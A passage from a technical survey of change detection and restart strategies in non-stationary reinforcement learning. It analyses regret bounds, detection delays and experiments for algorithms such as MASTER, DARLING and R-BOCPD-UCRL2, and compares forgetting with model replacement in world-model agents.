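In self-tuning regulation, as noted earlier, changes can show up during normal operation, so the controller does not need to probe for them. A simple case is a system whose output $y$ should stay at zero, such as the difference between a room's temperature and its target:

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + w_{t+1} .$$

Here $u_t$ is the control input and $w_{t+1}$ is random noise. The ideal input, $u_t = -(a/b)\,y_t$, cancels the predictable part of the output, so only noise remains and the output's average square equals the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

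Suppose $a$ changes from 0.5 to 0.9 while $b$ stays at 1. The old controller now leaves $y_{t+1} = 0.4\,y_t + w_{t+1}$, and the average squared output rises by 19%. If $b$ also changes, from 1 to 1.8, the ratio $a/b$ is still 0.5 and the output is again only noise. The controller cannot detect this change from its output, but missing it does no harm because the old control rule is still ideal. In switch 2, by contrast, the agent loses 0.1 per step because of a change it cannot see. Passive monitoring works in self-tuning regulation because any change that makes the old controller worse also raises the average squared output above that of the noise alone.

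*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* turns this into an algorithm. The controller first applies random inputs for a short period to estimate the system. It then controls the system normally and stores the squared output at regular intervals. When the average of the last $m$ stored values exceeds $\sigma^2 + \Delta/2$, the controller raises an alarm and estimates the system again. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest rise in output power that a change can cause under the theory's assumptions. A second alarm, for changes that make the old controller unstable, goes off when the controller requests an input well beyond the permitted range.

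With high probability there are no false alarms, every detection delay is of order $\log T$, and the total regret for $C$ changes is of order $(C+1)\log T$. For bandits with just two changes, by contrast, the worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. The logarithmic rate depends on strong conditions: the controller must know $\sigma^2$ and $\Delta$ in advance, every change must raise the output power by at least $\Delta$, and segments must be long enough for detection and re-estimation.

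The constants are also very large. In the example with the 19% rise, suppose the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the horizon is a million steps and the permitted failure probability is 0.1. The formula for $m$ then gives more than four million stored outputs, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With normally distributed noise and both regimes known, the delay rule gives a delay of about 100 steps. The paper has no experiments showing where the algorithm would fall between these extremes.

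### Control with two known regimes

An engineer sometimes knows both regimes but not when the switch happens. The remaining decision is when to change from the old regime's best policy to the new one's.

*Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli, 2022) studies a single, permanent change that occurs with probability $\rho$ at each step. The controller tracks the probability $p_t$ that the change has already happened, using the same Bayesian update as the two-mode agent, except that the regime never switches back. The paper proves that, for an approximate version of the regret, the best rule is to switch policies as soon as $p_t$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the current state. The threshold is higher in states where the next transition will reveal a lot about whether the change has happened, because the controller can wait for that evidence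 before switching.

The thresholds also depend on the relative losses from the two errors. In switch 1, playing B too early loses 0.3 per step and playing A too late loses 0.2. With $\rho = 0.01$, a controller that switches too early and cannot switch back waits 100 steps on average for the real change, losing an average of 30 units. Such a false alarm therefore loses as much as 150 steps of delay.

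In simulations, Dahlin and colleagues compared this controller with one that could see the regime. On a random MDP with five states, this controller's total cost was at most 0.7% higher. In an inventory problem where the pattern of customer demand changed, it was between 0.4% and 3.4% higher. They did not include a controller that never switched, so these percentages don't show how much there was to gain from switching. The approximation also assumes that the state soon stops depending on where it started, which would not hold in the two-state MDP.

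The rule doesn't choose actions for the information they provide, which is a weakness in problems like switch 2. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes with Model Changes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2017) uses two thresholds instead. The controller follows the old policy below the lower threshold and the new policy above the upper one. Between them, it follows whichever policy best distinguishes the two regimes, even if this loses some reward.

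For switch 2 with $\rho = 0.001$ and thresholds of 10% and 90%, the agent first plays A. Its belief in a change rises only because time passes, and reaches 10% after about 105 steps. The agent then plays B. If nothing has changed, the first reward of 0 lowers the belief far below 10% and the agent returns to A. If the switch has happened, about a dozen plays of B raise the belief to 90%. An agent with only the upper threshold would play A for about 2,300 steps and then switch to B without any evidence.

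### Testing whether the best values have changed

Many changes to an MDP don't require a new policy. For example, an action may start leading to a different state that is just as good as the old one. A test of the whole transition kernel would detect this irrelevant change, and it would need a lot of data if there are many state variables.

Li and colleagues therefore test the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected total discounted reward for taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. They show that if the MDP is stationary, so is the optimal Q-function, and that if the optimal Q-function is stationary, so is the optimal policy. The reverse does not hold, since a fall in A's mean from 0.8 to 0.6 changes the Q-function but not the best action. They would prefer to test the policy directly but consider the statistics too difficult, partly because several policies can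 be equally good.

Their test uses stored data and works as follows:

1. For each candidate change-point, estimate the optimal Q-function once from the data before it and once from the data after it.
2. Measure the difference between the two estimates, either as an average over the observed states and actions or as the largest difference anywhere. Give less weight to candidates near the ends, where one of the two estimates rests on little data.
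3. Take the largest result over all candidates and compare it with what chance would produce if nothing had changed. A simulation with artificial random noise provides this comparison.

Rarely visited state-action pairs are also a problem for this test because their estimates are noisy. The largest difference may come from noise in one of them and hide a real change elsewhere. One version of the test divides each difference by its estimated standard error, which makes it better at finding changes but somewhat more prone to false alarms.

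To find the latest change-point, Li and colleagues start with the most recent data and extend the window backwards until the test rejects stationarity. They applied this method to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which an app sent American medical interns messages encouraging physical activity. Each week for 26 weeks, interns were randomly assigned to receive these messages or not. Interns may get used to the messages or tired of them, so the agent's actions may cause the change. The strict piecewise-stationary model excludes changes caused this way.

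The researchers learned policies from the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how many steps per day the interns would take under each policy. For 141 interns in emergency medicine, the test detected a change. A policy learned only from data after the change led to an estimated 130 to 170 more steps per day, or about 2%, than one learned from all the data. For 125 interns in family practice, the test detected no change, so the two policies were the same.

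For 211 interns in pediatrics, the test found a change, but the policy learned from all the data was better by 40 to 110 steps per day. There were probably two changes in this group, and after the second the interns seem to have responded much as they had before the first. Discarding all the earlier data was therefore a mistake, even though the detector was probably right that something had changed.

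## Detect-and-restart algorithms and their guarantees

Most detection-based algorithms with regret guarantees run a learner made for a fixed environment, apply a change detector to some of the data, and discard everything and restart the learner when the detector signals a change. If every alarm came immediately, this would give the best possible order of regret. A good learner has regret of about $\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ unchanging steps, so the total over $N+1$ equal segments is $(N+1)\sqrt{T/(N+1)} = \sqrt{(N+1)T}$. The difficulty is detecting changes with little enough added regret to keep this rate.

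Ideally, the algorithm is also prior-free, needing no advance knowledge of how often or how much the environment changes. Scheduled restarts and sliding windows are not prior-free because someone has to choose their length. Wei and Luo describe an earlier workaround, in which a second learner treats the possible window lengths as the actions of a bandit and learns which works best. This trial and error adds regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Over a million steps that is about 32,000, or ten times $\sqrt{NT}$ for ten changes.

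### R-BOCPD-UCRL2

Alami and colleagues combine UCRL2 with Bayesian online change-point detection, both described earlier, and run a separate detector for each state-action pair. Each detector keeps one forecaster for every possible start of the current regime. A forecaster whose data contain $n$ transitions, $n_x$ of them to state $x$, predicts $x$ next with probability $(n_x+1)/(n+S)$. After each new transition, the detector multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the transition. It raises an alarm when a forecaster with a later start outweighs the one that began at the last restart. To limit false alarms, later forecasters start with a penalty factor of about one over the number of observations since that restart.

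Suppose there are two states, and an action has led to state 1 in 80 of 100 trials. The action then starts leading to state 2 every time. The old forecaster gives the first transition after the change a probability of 21/102 and the second 22/103. A new forecaster that starts at the change gives them 1/2 and 2/3. After four transitions, the new forecaster has assigned the data since the change 90 times the probability that the old one has, and after five, about 320 times. The alarm sounds when this ratio exceeds the penalty, which is about 105, so it sounds at the fifth transition. The algorithm then deletes its data on all state-action pairs and restarts UCRL2.

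For $N$ changes, the regret bound is

$$34\,DS\sqrt{ANT\log(T/\delta)} \;+\; \text{the sum of the detection delays},$$

where each delay is roughly $\log(N/\delta)$ divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old transition distributions. Alami and colleagues believe that this is the first bound to grow like $\sqrt{T}$, but Wei and Luo had published one two years earlier.

The bound gives no useful guarantee when only the rewards change, because the detectors, as published, use only the sequence of states. Such a change leaves the transition kernel as it was, so the divergence is zero and the bound is infinite. In a bandit, which has a single state, the algorithm could never raise an alarm. The bound also counts each delay in observations, as if every step gave a new sample from the distribution that changed. The algorithm does not deliberately probe, so a change at a rarely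 visited state-action pair can take far longer to detect than the formula predicts.

In simulations on randomly generated MDPs of several sizes, R-BOCPD-UCRL2 collected more reward than plain UCRL2, UCRL2 with scheduled restarts and two sliding-window versions. Its reward was close to that of an oracle version of UCRL2 that was given every change-point in advance. Because the oracle also relearns each regime from scratch, this result shows that detection delays were short compared with the time spent relearning, but not that restarting from scratch was a good response. Alami and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm mainly detects large changes.

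### MASTER

Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, detects changes from rewards alone. It works with almost any optimistic learner, meaning one whose estimate of the best achievable reward is very unlikely to be too low. If rewards fall well below this estimate, as after switch 1 in the two-action example, something has changed. Switch 2 is harder to detect because the learner rarely plays B, the action that improved. MASTER therefore keeps starting fresh copies of the learner, which try every action again.

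It works as follows:

1. MASTER divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps.
2. At the start of a block of $2^n$ steps, it divides the block into slots of each shorter length $2^m$. For each slot, it schedules a new copy of the learner with a probability of about $\sqrt{2^m/2^n}$.
3. At every step, the shortest copy scheduled for that step chooses the action and learns from the result. The other copies pause.
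4. After every step, MASTER runs two tests. If either one fails, it deletes all copies and begins again with a block of one step.

A block of 1,024 steps contains on average two copies of 256 steps, four of 64 steps and eight of 16 steps, along with copies of other lengths. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, while small changes need longer copies. Because the shortest copy always has priority, a long copy never delays the detection of a large change.

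Let $U_t$ be the lowest estimate of the best achievable reward that MASTER has output so far in the block. Test 1 fails if a copy finishes with an average reward well above $U_t$:

$$\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{\tau} R_\tau \;\ge\; U_t + 9\hat\rho(2^m).$$

This test is for detecting improvements such as switch 2, since a new copy can discover that B now yields 0.9 when the old estimate was close to 0.8. Test 2 fails if the rewards since the start of the block average more than $3\hat\rho$ below the estimates, as they would after switch 1. The margin $\hat\rho(t)$ is the learner's average regret bound over $t$ steps, multiplied by $6(\log_2 T+1)\ln(T/\delta)$.

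Wei and Luo's bound has the optimal order described earlier. In a continuing task, MASTER requires the largest diameter as input, or else either the number of changes or the amount of variation. Without any of these, it can use the workaround with a second learner, which adds $T^{3/4}$ to the bound.

### Why MASTER's tests rarely matter in practice

In 2024, Gerogiannis and colleagues examined the constants in these tests. A learner's average regret bound over $t$ steps is at least $1/\sqrt{t}$ under Wei and Luo's assumptions, so the margin in Test 1 is at least

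$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\ln(T/\delta)}{\sqrt{t}} .$$

For a million steps and a failure probability of 0.1, this is about 18 even for a copy that runs for the entire horizon. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, no copy can exceed the estimate by more than 1, so Test 1 can never fail.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that Test 1 cannot detect any change unless the horizon is at least 1.24 billion steps. The margin in Test 2 is a third as large, so by the same calculation Test 2 could detect a change after about 80 million steps. Both figures assume the largest possible change and the most favourable learner. For a two-armed bandit with the learner that Wei and Luo propose, the minimum horizon is 143 billion steps. The gap in switch 2 is 0.1, and for gaps of that size Gerogiannis and colleagues give a minimum of about 313 billion steps, even with the most favourable learner.

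When none of its tests can fail, MASTER still starts new copies at random times, so it behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. In bandit simulations by Gerogiannis and colleagues, algorithms with standard change detectors consistently outperformed both MASTER and random restarts.

They also show that MASTER's regret bound exceeds $T$ for horizons up to about $4 \times 10^{14}$ steps, which would take more than 12,000 years at a thousand steps per second. Many regret bounds have this problem to some degree. In the two-state MDP with ten changes, the first term of the bound for R-BOCPD-UCRL2 exceeds $T$ for horizons up to about 24 billion steps. An algorithm with a loose bound may still work well, but MASTER's constants are also the thresholds of its tests, so they determine its behavior. A user could lower the thresholds, but the proof would no longer apply.

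In 2026, Gerogiannis and colleagues reported an error in the proof of MASTER's bound. The proof has to show that after a change, MASTER soon schedules a copy long enough to detect it. It assumes that, given that no alarm has yet ended the block, the slots are still independent coin flips with their original probabilities. They object that earlier flips influence when the block ends, so this condition changes the probabilities. They doubt the error is easy to repair and think it could invalidate the bound.

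This conclusion seems too strong. Whether a block is still running at the start of a slot depends only on earlier events, and the coin flip for that slot has no effect until the slot begins, so the flip's probability is the same whether or not the block has lasted that long. However, the proof also conditions on the estimate that MASTER outputs at that step, which depends on the copy in control. Counting only the slots that begin later would probably remove this dependence. The claimed rate may well be correct, but the thresholds would still be too high for practical use.

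### DARLING

The same 2026 paper introduces DARLING, a prior-free algorithm for episodic MDPs. It can wrap any learner with a good regret bound for fixed environments, and it tests the rewards and transitions directly.

For each combination of a state $s$, an action $a$ and a step $h$ of the episode, DARLING keeps a history of rewards. It also keeps a history for each possible next state, recording a 1 when the transition led there and a 0 when it didn't. In an MDP with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, there are 400 reward histories and 4,000 transition histories. A change in the kernel shifts the mean of at least two transition histories, so DARLING only has to test for shifts in means. Gerogiannis and colleagues use the generalized likelihood ratio test, but their proof holds for any detector with a short enough delay.

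The data for these histories come only from probing episodes, in which DARLING chooses every action at random, so a change in the learner's policy can't cause a false alarm. The learner never receives these data, so its regret bound still applies between restarts. If any history triggers the test, DARLING resets the learner and deletes all histories at the end of the episode.

This strict separation wastes evidence. After switch 1, an agent that plays A receives relevant data at every step, and a well-tuned CUSUM test would raise an alarm after about 16 steps. If DARLING probed once every 100 steps and split its probes evenly between two actions, it would need about 3,200 steps to collect 16 new observations of A. The separation is more useful for changes like switch 2, which ordinary episodes rarely reveal.

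DARLING also tests each history separately. If a wet floor makes a robot slip in every state, thousands of histories may change together, but DARLING cannot detect the change until one of them contains enough evidence by itself. A test that pooled the data could detect it much sooner.

### The probing rate

DARLING faces the trade-off between probing and delay described earlier, now with $N$ changes. If detecting each change takes $c$ probing episodes and a fraction $\alpha$ of all episodes are probing episodes, the total loss is at most about

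$$H\alpha T + \frac{HcN}{\alpha}.$$

The two terms balance when $\alpha$ is proportional to $\sqrt{N/T}$, and both are then of order $\sqrt{NT}$.

DARLING doesn't know $N$, so it uses its own number of restarts. After $k-1$ restarts, it makes one episode in every $1/\alpha_k$ a probing episode, with

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sqrt{k\,SAH}}{2\sqrt{T}\,\log^2 T}.$$

DARLING probes more often as it detects more changes. It probes too rarely at first, but this has little effect on the order of the regret. The delay for the $k$th change is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt{k}$ over $N$ changes is about $2\sqrt{N}$, so the total delay is only about twice what it would be if DARLING had known $N$ and always probed at the corresponding rate. The formula for the probing rate requires the horizon $T$ in advance.

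### Lower and upper bounds

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, there is a piecewise-stationary episodic MDP on which its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$. Their proof constructs a search problem that starts afresh after every change:

1. The agent begins each episode in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then moves down a tree, choosing one of $A$ branches at each level, until it reaches a leaf and takes a final action.
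2. The final action leads to a good state or a bad state, each with probability 1/2. The agent stays there, and in the good state it collects about $H/3$ units of reward by the end of the episode.
3. One combination of time, leaf and action leads to the good state with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. There are on the order of $SAH$ combinations to search.

A second MDP is identical except that another combination, the one the agent tries least often, has probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$. In a segment of $n$ episodes, the agent tries this combination at most about $n/(SAH)$ times. It would need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries to tell the two MDPs apart, so it cannot do so reliably if $\varepsilon$ is around $\sqrt{SAH/n}$. In at least one of the two MDPs, it therefore makes the wrong choice in a constant fraction of episodes, losing about $\varepsilon H$ each time and about $\sqrt{SAH^3 n}$ per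 segment.

The special combinations in one segment give no information about those in the next. With $N+1$ segments of $T/(N+1)$ episodes each, the losses add up to $\sqrt{SAH^3(N+1)T}$.

DARLING's upper bound has the same order, up to logarithmic factors. It is the sum of the learner's regret on each segment, the losses from probing and detection delays, and a small term for false alarms and missed changes. The table compares this bound with those of the other two algorithms. The bound for R-BOCPD-UCRL2 applies to continuing tasks and is expressed in steps, while the others are expressed in episodes.

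| Algorithm | Data for the tests | Exploration for detecting changes | Regret bound, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-BOCPD-UCRL2 | Next states | None | $DS\sqrt{ANT}$ plus delays |
| MASTER with optimistic Q-learning | Rewards | Fresh copies of the learner | $\sqrt{SAH^5NT}$ |
| DARLING with an optimal learner | Rewards and next states | Episodes of random actions | $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$ |

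DARLING's bound and the lower bound do not fully match because they apply to different problems. DARLING's bound assumes that an agent acting at random can reach every state at every step. The MDPs used to prove the lower bound violate this assumption, because only the waiting state and the top of the tree can be reached at the second step of an episode. Problems that satisfy the assumption might allow regret below the lower bound.

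The upper bound also treats the probability $p$ of reaching the rarest state as a constant, although $p$ can't exceed $1/S$. The detection delay in the proof grows with $(A/p)^2$. Even in the best case, this adds a term of order $(SA)^{3/2}\sqrt{HNT}$, which exceeds the stated rate when $SA$ is larger than $H$. A sharper inequality for the number of samples would probably remove this excess. The current proof supports the optimal order in $N$ and $T$ but not fully in the size of the MDP.

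### Experiments under switches and drift

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten benchmarks, five with finite tables of states and five with linear features. The first group included combination locks, grid worlds with several rooms, and a river in which the agent must swim against the current. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes. They tested the harshest setting described earlier, with about 659 changes per run, along with random schedules with about 76 and 9 changes, and gradual drift.

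DARLING collected the most reward in every setting with abrupt switches. It also did well under drift, and on the tabular benchmarks it beat a method that was given the amount of variation in advance. It took about 0.8 milliseconds per episode on the tabular benchmarks and 1.7 on the linear ones.

Some of these comparisons favored DARLING. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER would have needed at least $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes before its tests could detect anything in their simplest tabular setting. DARLING also used learners with the best possible order of regret in a fixed environment, while the published versions of MASTER use weaker ones. The comparisons don't include DARLING's learners without its detector, so they don't show how much the detector contributed.

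It may have contributed very little. Gerogiannis and colleagues write that they set the probing rate by the formula above. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula gives one probing episode in about 2,600, or 20 in the whole run. At the test threshold they report, a history needs at least 14 observations before it can trigger an alarm, even if a mean jumps from 0 to 1. With 20 probing episodes and four actions, a typical history would contain no more than five observations. In a linear MDP with ten features, the corresponding formula gives four probing episodes in 50,000.

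If the experiments followed these formulas exactly, DARLING could hardly ever have detected a change in MDPs of this size, and its learner would have run without a restart. Perhaps the experiments used larger MDPs or a higher probing rate than the formula gives. Otherwise, the advantage must have come mainly from the learner. That would also explain the good results when the environment changed every 76 episodes, since about 34 changes would have occurred between consecutive probing episodes.

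### When states are hard to reach

Each episode begins in a single given state, so DARLING's reachability condition, read literally, fails at the first step of any MDP with more than one state. The condition presumably applies only to later steps.

Even then it rules out many problems. Suppose the agent must make ten correct left-or-right choices in a row to reach a reward. Acting at random, it succeeds about once in 1,024 episodes, so observing the final state 14 times would take more than 14,000 probing episodes. Combination locks have this structure, and Gerogiannis and colleagues include one in their benchmarks.

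The agent's loss depends on how the reward changes. If the reward at the end of the sequence disappears, a trained agent can notice this in its ordinary episodes, but DARLING's detector doesn't use those data. The agent may therefore follow an outdated policy until its learner corrects itself. If a larger reward appears at the end of a different sequence, the agent can't see it in ordinary episodes and almost never finds it by random probing. It then loses the difference between the two rewards in every episode for the rest of the segment. No algorithm can avoid all of this loss, because even an agent that knows when the change happened needs a long search to find a reward behind ten unknown choices.

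Detection is also slow in less extreme cases. In the bandit version of switch 2, collecting 25 observations of B at a probing rate of 0.03 took about 830 steps. In an MDP with 10 equally reachable states and 4 actions, a change may affect only one state-action pair at one step of the episode. Only one probing episode in 40 then yields a relevant observation, so collecting 25 of them at the same probing rate takes about 33,000 episodes.

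For linear MDPs with $d$ features, the representative sample consists of $d$ state-action pairs at each step, and random actions have to reach each pair with probability at least $1/(2d)$. The theoretical version finds these pairs by running a period of random episodes at the start and after every restart. With 4 actions, 10 features and 10 steps per episode, this period would take more than 30,000 of the 50,000 episodes. In the experiments, Gerogiannis and colleagues skipped it and chose pairs with linearly independent features. They report that the choice of pairs made little difference.

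### When changes come too close together

The spacing that DARLING's guarantee requires between changes is very long. Let $m_k$ be the number of episodes it takes to collect a clean sample before the $k$-th change. If the detector itself needed almost no data, the proof by Gerogiannis and colleagues would give

$$m_k \approx \frac{1}{\alpha_k}\cdot\frac{A^2 \ln T}{2p^2}.$$

In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, $p$ is at most 0.1. For a horizon of 50,000 episodes, the first change would have to come after more than 22 million episodes. This required time grows more slowly than the horizon, but it exceeds the horizon until the horizon reaches nearly 4 trillion episodes. DARLING's guarantee therefore has much the same problem that Gerogiannis and colleagues found in MASTER's. The experiments mostly violate the assumptions, so their good results show that the algorithm can do well outside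 the conditions of its theorem, but they are not evidence for the theorem's regret rate.

When changes come too close together, the algorithm can miss a segment, and the agent may follow the wrong policy throughout it. The direct loss is at most $H$ times the number of episodes in the segment, so it is small for short segments, but the effect on later detection can last longer.

The mixed baselines that Gafni and colleagues describe can cause a series of missed changes. Suppose action A's mean is 0.8 for 40 plays and then 0.6 for 40 plays, and the detector misses the change, so its baseline is now 0.7. If the mean returns to 0.8, the jump relative to the baseline is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Evidence grows with the square of the jump, so it accumulates a quarter as fast. The detector may miss this change too, which contaminates the next baseline.

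At each step, Anytime Tracking CUSUM compares the averages before and after every possible split point in the data since its last restart. It restarts if any difference, measured relative to the noise, exceeds a threshold that rises slowly with time. The algorithm requires the noise level as input, but not the horizon or the number of changes.

Gafni and colleagues prove that missed changes can reduce the evidence for a later change by at most an amount that grows logarithmically with the time since the last restart. The detector would have caught any change large and long-lasting enough to distort the baseline more than this. In one simulation with five changes over 1,200 steps, the algorithm missed the second and third but still detected a later one.

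For squared error, the earlier upper bound on regret, of order $\sigma^2(N+1)\log T$, requires no minimum separation between changes. Gafni and colleagues add a lower bound of order $\sigma^2(N+1)\log(T/(N+1))$, so no algorithm could do much better.

Whether DARLING could also do without it is an open question. Gafni and colleagues' learner receives a sample of the changing mean at every step, whatever it predicts. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, has to give up reward to sample states and actions that its policy avoids, and a missed change distorts its policy as well as its detector. Gafni and colleagues' result for absolute error, which is closer to the reward an agent loses by choosing a worse action, is somewhat encouraging. They state a lower bound of order $\sqrt{NT}$, the same order as the best regret for bandits and MDPs with $N$ changes. Closely spaced changes might therefore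 not increase the order of the regret, but this is only a lower bound, and they leave the matching guarantee to future work.

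## What to keep and what to discard after a switch

Detect-and-restart algorithms respond to an alarm by deleting everything they have learned. Alternatives include continuing to train as if nothing had happened, deleting the old data but keeping the learned model, replacing the model, and returning to a model stored during an earlier regime. The best choice depends on what the switch changed, but an alarm often indicates only that something has changed.

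### The cost of updating values

A small change to an MDP can alter the best action in almost every state. If a bridge closes, drivers many streets away may need a different route. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) studies how much computation it takes to keep up with such changes. In each round, an adversary picks one action in one state and moves some probability from one next state to another. The algorithm is given the exact change and must update its estimate of the highest total reward achievable from the starting state.

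For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, they prove that in the worst case this takes time nearly proportional to $SAH$ per change, under an assumption discussed below. Recomputing every value backwards from the last step takes about as long, if each action has few possible next states. With a million states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion operations after every change.

The proof turns a problem about sets into an MDP. The problem has two lists of $n$ sets, the B sets and the C sets, with elements drawn from a small common pool. The goal is to distinguish the case where some C set is contained in a B set from the case where no C set overlaps any B set by more than a little. In the simplest version of the MDP, the agent chooses a B set, lands on a random element of it, and gets a reward only if that element is also in the current C set.

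Suppose the B sets are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and the current C set is {4, 5}. The agent should choose {4, 5, 6}, which succeeds with probability 2/3. Replacing the C set with {1, 4} takes two changes to the MDP, for elements 1 and 5, and lowers the best probability to 1/3. The value of the starting state therefore shows how well the current C set fits into the best B set. Because the pool is small, going through all $n$ C sets takes only slightly more than $n$ changes, but it checks $n^2$ pairs. If each update took far fewer than $n$ operations, the agent could solve the set problem in far fewer than $n^2$ operations, which the assumption rules out. Papadimitriou and Peng then give the agent several attempts per episode, which widens the gap in value so much that even a rough estimate is hard to maintain.

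The theorem assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which holds, roughly, that no algorithm for Boolean satisfiability, a basic logic puzzle, can do much better in the worst case than trying every combination of true and false values. SETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced AI-generated refutations of a weaker hypothesis that SETH implies (Voss, 2026, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*). The theorem therefore no longer rules out a fast way to update values.

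The link between the two problems still holds, so a fast update method would also solve the set problem quickly. The refutation doesn't by itself provide such a method. According to Voss, Anthropic's algorithm for satisfiability beats brute force only for puzzles with more than $10^{10000}$ variables, so it has no near-term practical use.

Adding a new action is easier than changing an old one. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average time per added action grows like $H^5/\epsilon^3$, up to logarithms, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. This time does not depend on the number of states. A new action can only raise values, so the algorithm can ignore small increases and pass on only the larger ones, which can't happen very often. The result does not assume SETH.

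After a switch, an agent can recompute its whole policy and still use all the data that remain valid. If one of 400 state-action pairs changes, the agent may need to replan over all 400, but only its estimate for that pair is wrong. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting may be better than updating, but their result is about computation, not about which data to keep.

### Discarding the data or the model

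An agent with a neural network can discard its data but keep what the network has learned from them. Yang (2026) tests this in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* with DreamerV3, which learns a world model (a network that predicts the results of actions) and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. The world model learns from a replay buffer of past transitions. Just after a switch, almost everything in the buffer is from the old regime.

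To detect the switch, Yang runs CUSUM on the world model's prediction loss. This loss also changes before any switch because the model is still learning, so a fixed baseline would cause false alarms. The detector therefore takes a reading every 100 frames of simulation and compares it with the mean and standard deviation of about the last 100 readings. It subtracts half a standard deviation from each reading's deviation, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 8 standard deviations. If the loss jumps to three standard deviations above the baseline, the total rises by 2.5 per reading and the alarm comes after about 400 frames. Slow changes also move the baseline, so they rarely trigger an alarm, and the detector would probably miss gradual motor wear.

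Yang trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of its motors. Starting from the same trained agent, Yang compared three responses:

- **Continue:** train on the full buffer of about 150,000 transitions.
- **Forget:** limit the buffer to the latest 10,000 transitions, but keep the networks.
- **Replace:** reset the parts of the world model that predict what happens next, but keep the policy and the encoder, which converts observations into the model's internal representation.

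Yang writes that forgetting and replacing differ only in whether the agent discards the learned dynamics. This implies that the replacing agent also discards its old data. The table shows the average return per episode over three runs.

| Change | Frames after the switch | Continue | Replace | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
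| | All 90,000 | 260 | 351 | 414 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |
| | All 90,000 | 173 | 354 | 404 |

The agent that continued as before never recovered. Replacing the dynamics networks caused a second collapse while the new ones learned from scratch, but the agent then caught up to within the variation between runs. Yang's explanation is that the encoder remains valid because a switch in dynamics changes how states evolve but not how observations correspond to states.

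In these comparisons, Yang triggered the response at the known time of the switch. In a separate test with doubled gravity, the detector raised its alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the switch in three runs, with no earlier false alarms. Over the last 60,000 frames, forgetting then gave a return about 203 higher than continuing did, the same advantage as with a known switch time.

Discarding old data hurt performance when gravity rose by only half. The agent that kept its data recovered to about 900, roughly its level before the switch, while the agent that discarded its data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old data was still valid after the milder change.

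The evidence comes from one walking task, and all runs started from the same trained agent, so the results may partly reflect that agent's peculiarities. Yang also did not train an agent under doubled gravity from the beginning, so it is unclear how close 459 is to the best possible return.

### Partial, adaptive and selective restarts

Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, look for less wasteful ways to restart a learner that keeps a table of values. They start from RestartQ-UCB, the algorithm by Mao and colleagues that restarts on a schedule. RestartQ-UCB sets every value to the highest possible total reward and lowers it as evidence comes in, so the agent keeps trying an action until it has reason to think the action is poor. Each restart resets all the values to the maximum.

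A partial restart raises each value only as far as the environment could have moved it. Nonaka and colleagues prove that between any two episodes, an optimal value changes by at most

$$\Delta_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_p\, Q_{\max},$$

where $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_p$ are the total variation in rewards and transitions and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest optimal value at any later step, in whichever of the two episodes gives the lower figure. Suppose an episode has five steps and the agent has learned that an action is worth 0.4. With $\Delta_r = 0.1$, $\Delta_p = 0.2$ and $Q_{\max} = 1$, a partial restart raises the value to 0.6, whereas a full restart at the first step would raise it to 5. The agent then needs much less evidence to rule out a poor action. The method requires the amount of variation in advance, and it saves less when the environment may have changed a lot.

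An adaptive restart happens only when relearning seems worthwhile. The agent measures how many episodes it first took to learn and uses this number as a window. It records its reward in the first window ($r_L$), in its best window so far ($r_B$) and in the latest one ($r_C$). If there is time for $n$ more windows, it restarts when

$$n\,r_C < r_L + (n-1)\,r_B .$$

Suppose the agent earned 100 per window while learning and 400 at its best, and now earns 300. With ten windows left, it can expect 3,000 if it continues and 3,700 if it restarts. With two windows left, continuing is better, by 600 to 500. The rule is based on the assumption that relearning can bring back the old best reward, so it may recommend a pointless restart when the new regime offers lower rewards. It also can't detect improvements such as switch 2, which leave the agent's current reward unchanged.

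Selective restarts adjust only part of the value table. When the agent revisits a state-action pair, it compares the new value estimate with the one from its previous visit. Depending on the difference, it may raise or lower the values of the pairs that led there, with larger adjustments for actions that already look good.

Nonaka and colleagues tested these methods on a random MDP with five states and on a combination lock. Partial and adaptive restarts together reduced RestartQ-UCB's dynamic regret by 74% on the random MDP and by 45% on a lock that changed abruptly. Selective restarts had 91% less regret than RestartQ-UCB on the same lock. But the selective version used a different learner, RandomizedQ, which adjusts its values more quickly. Nonaka and colleagues did not test RandomizedQ without selective restarts, so the 91% reduction can't be credited to the restarts alone. The selective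 version's regret also began to grow after several thousand episodes, and its update rule has no supporting proof.

### Banks of stored models

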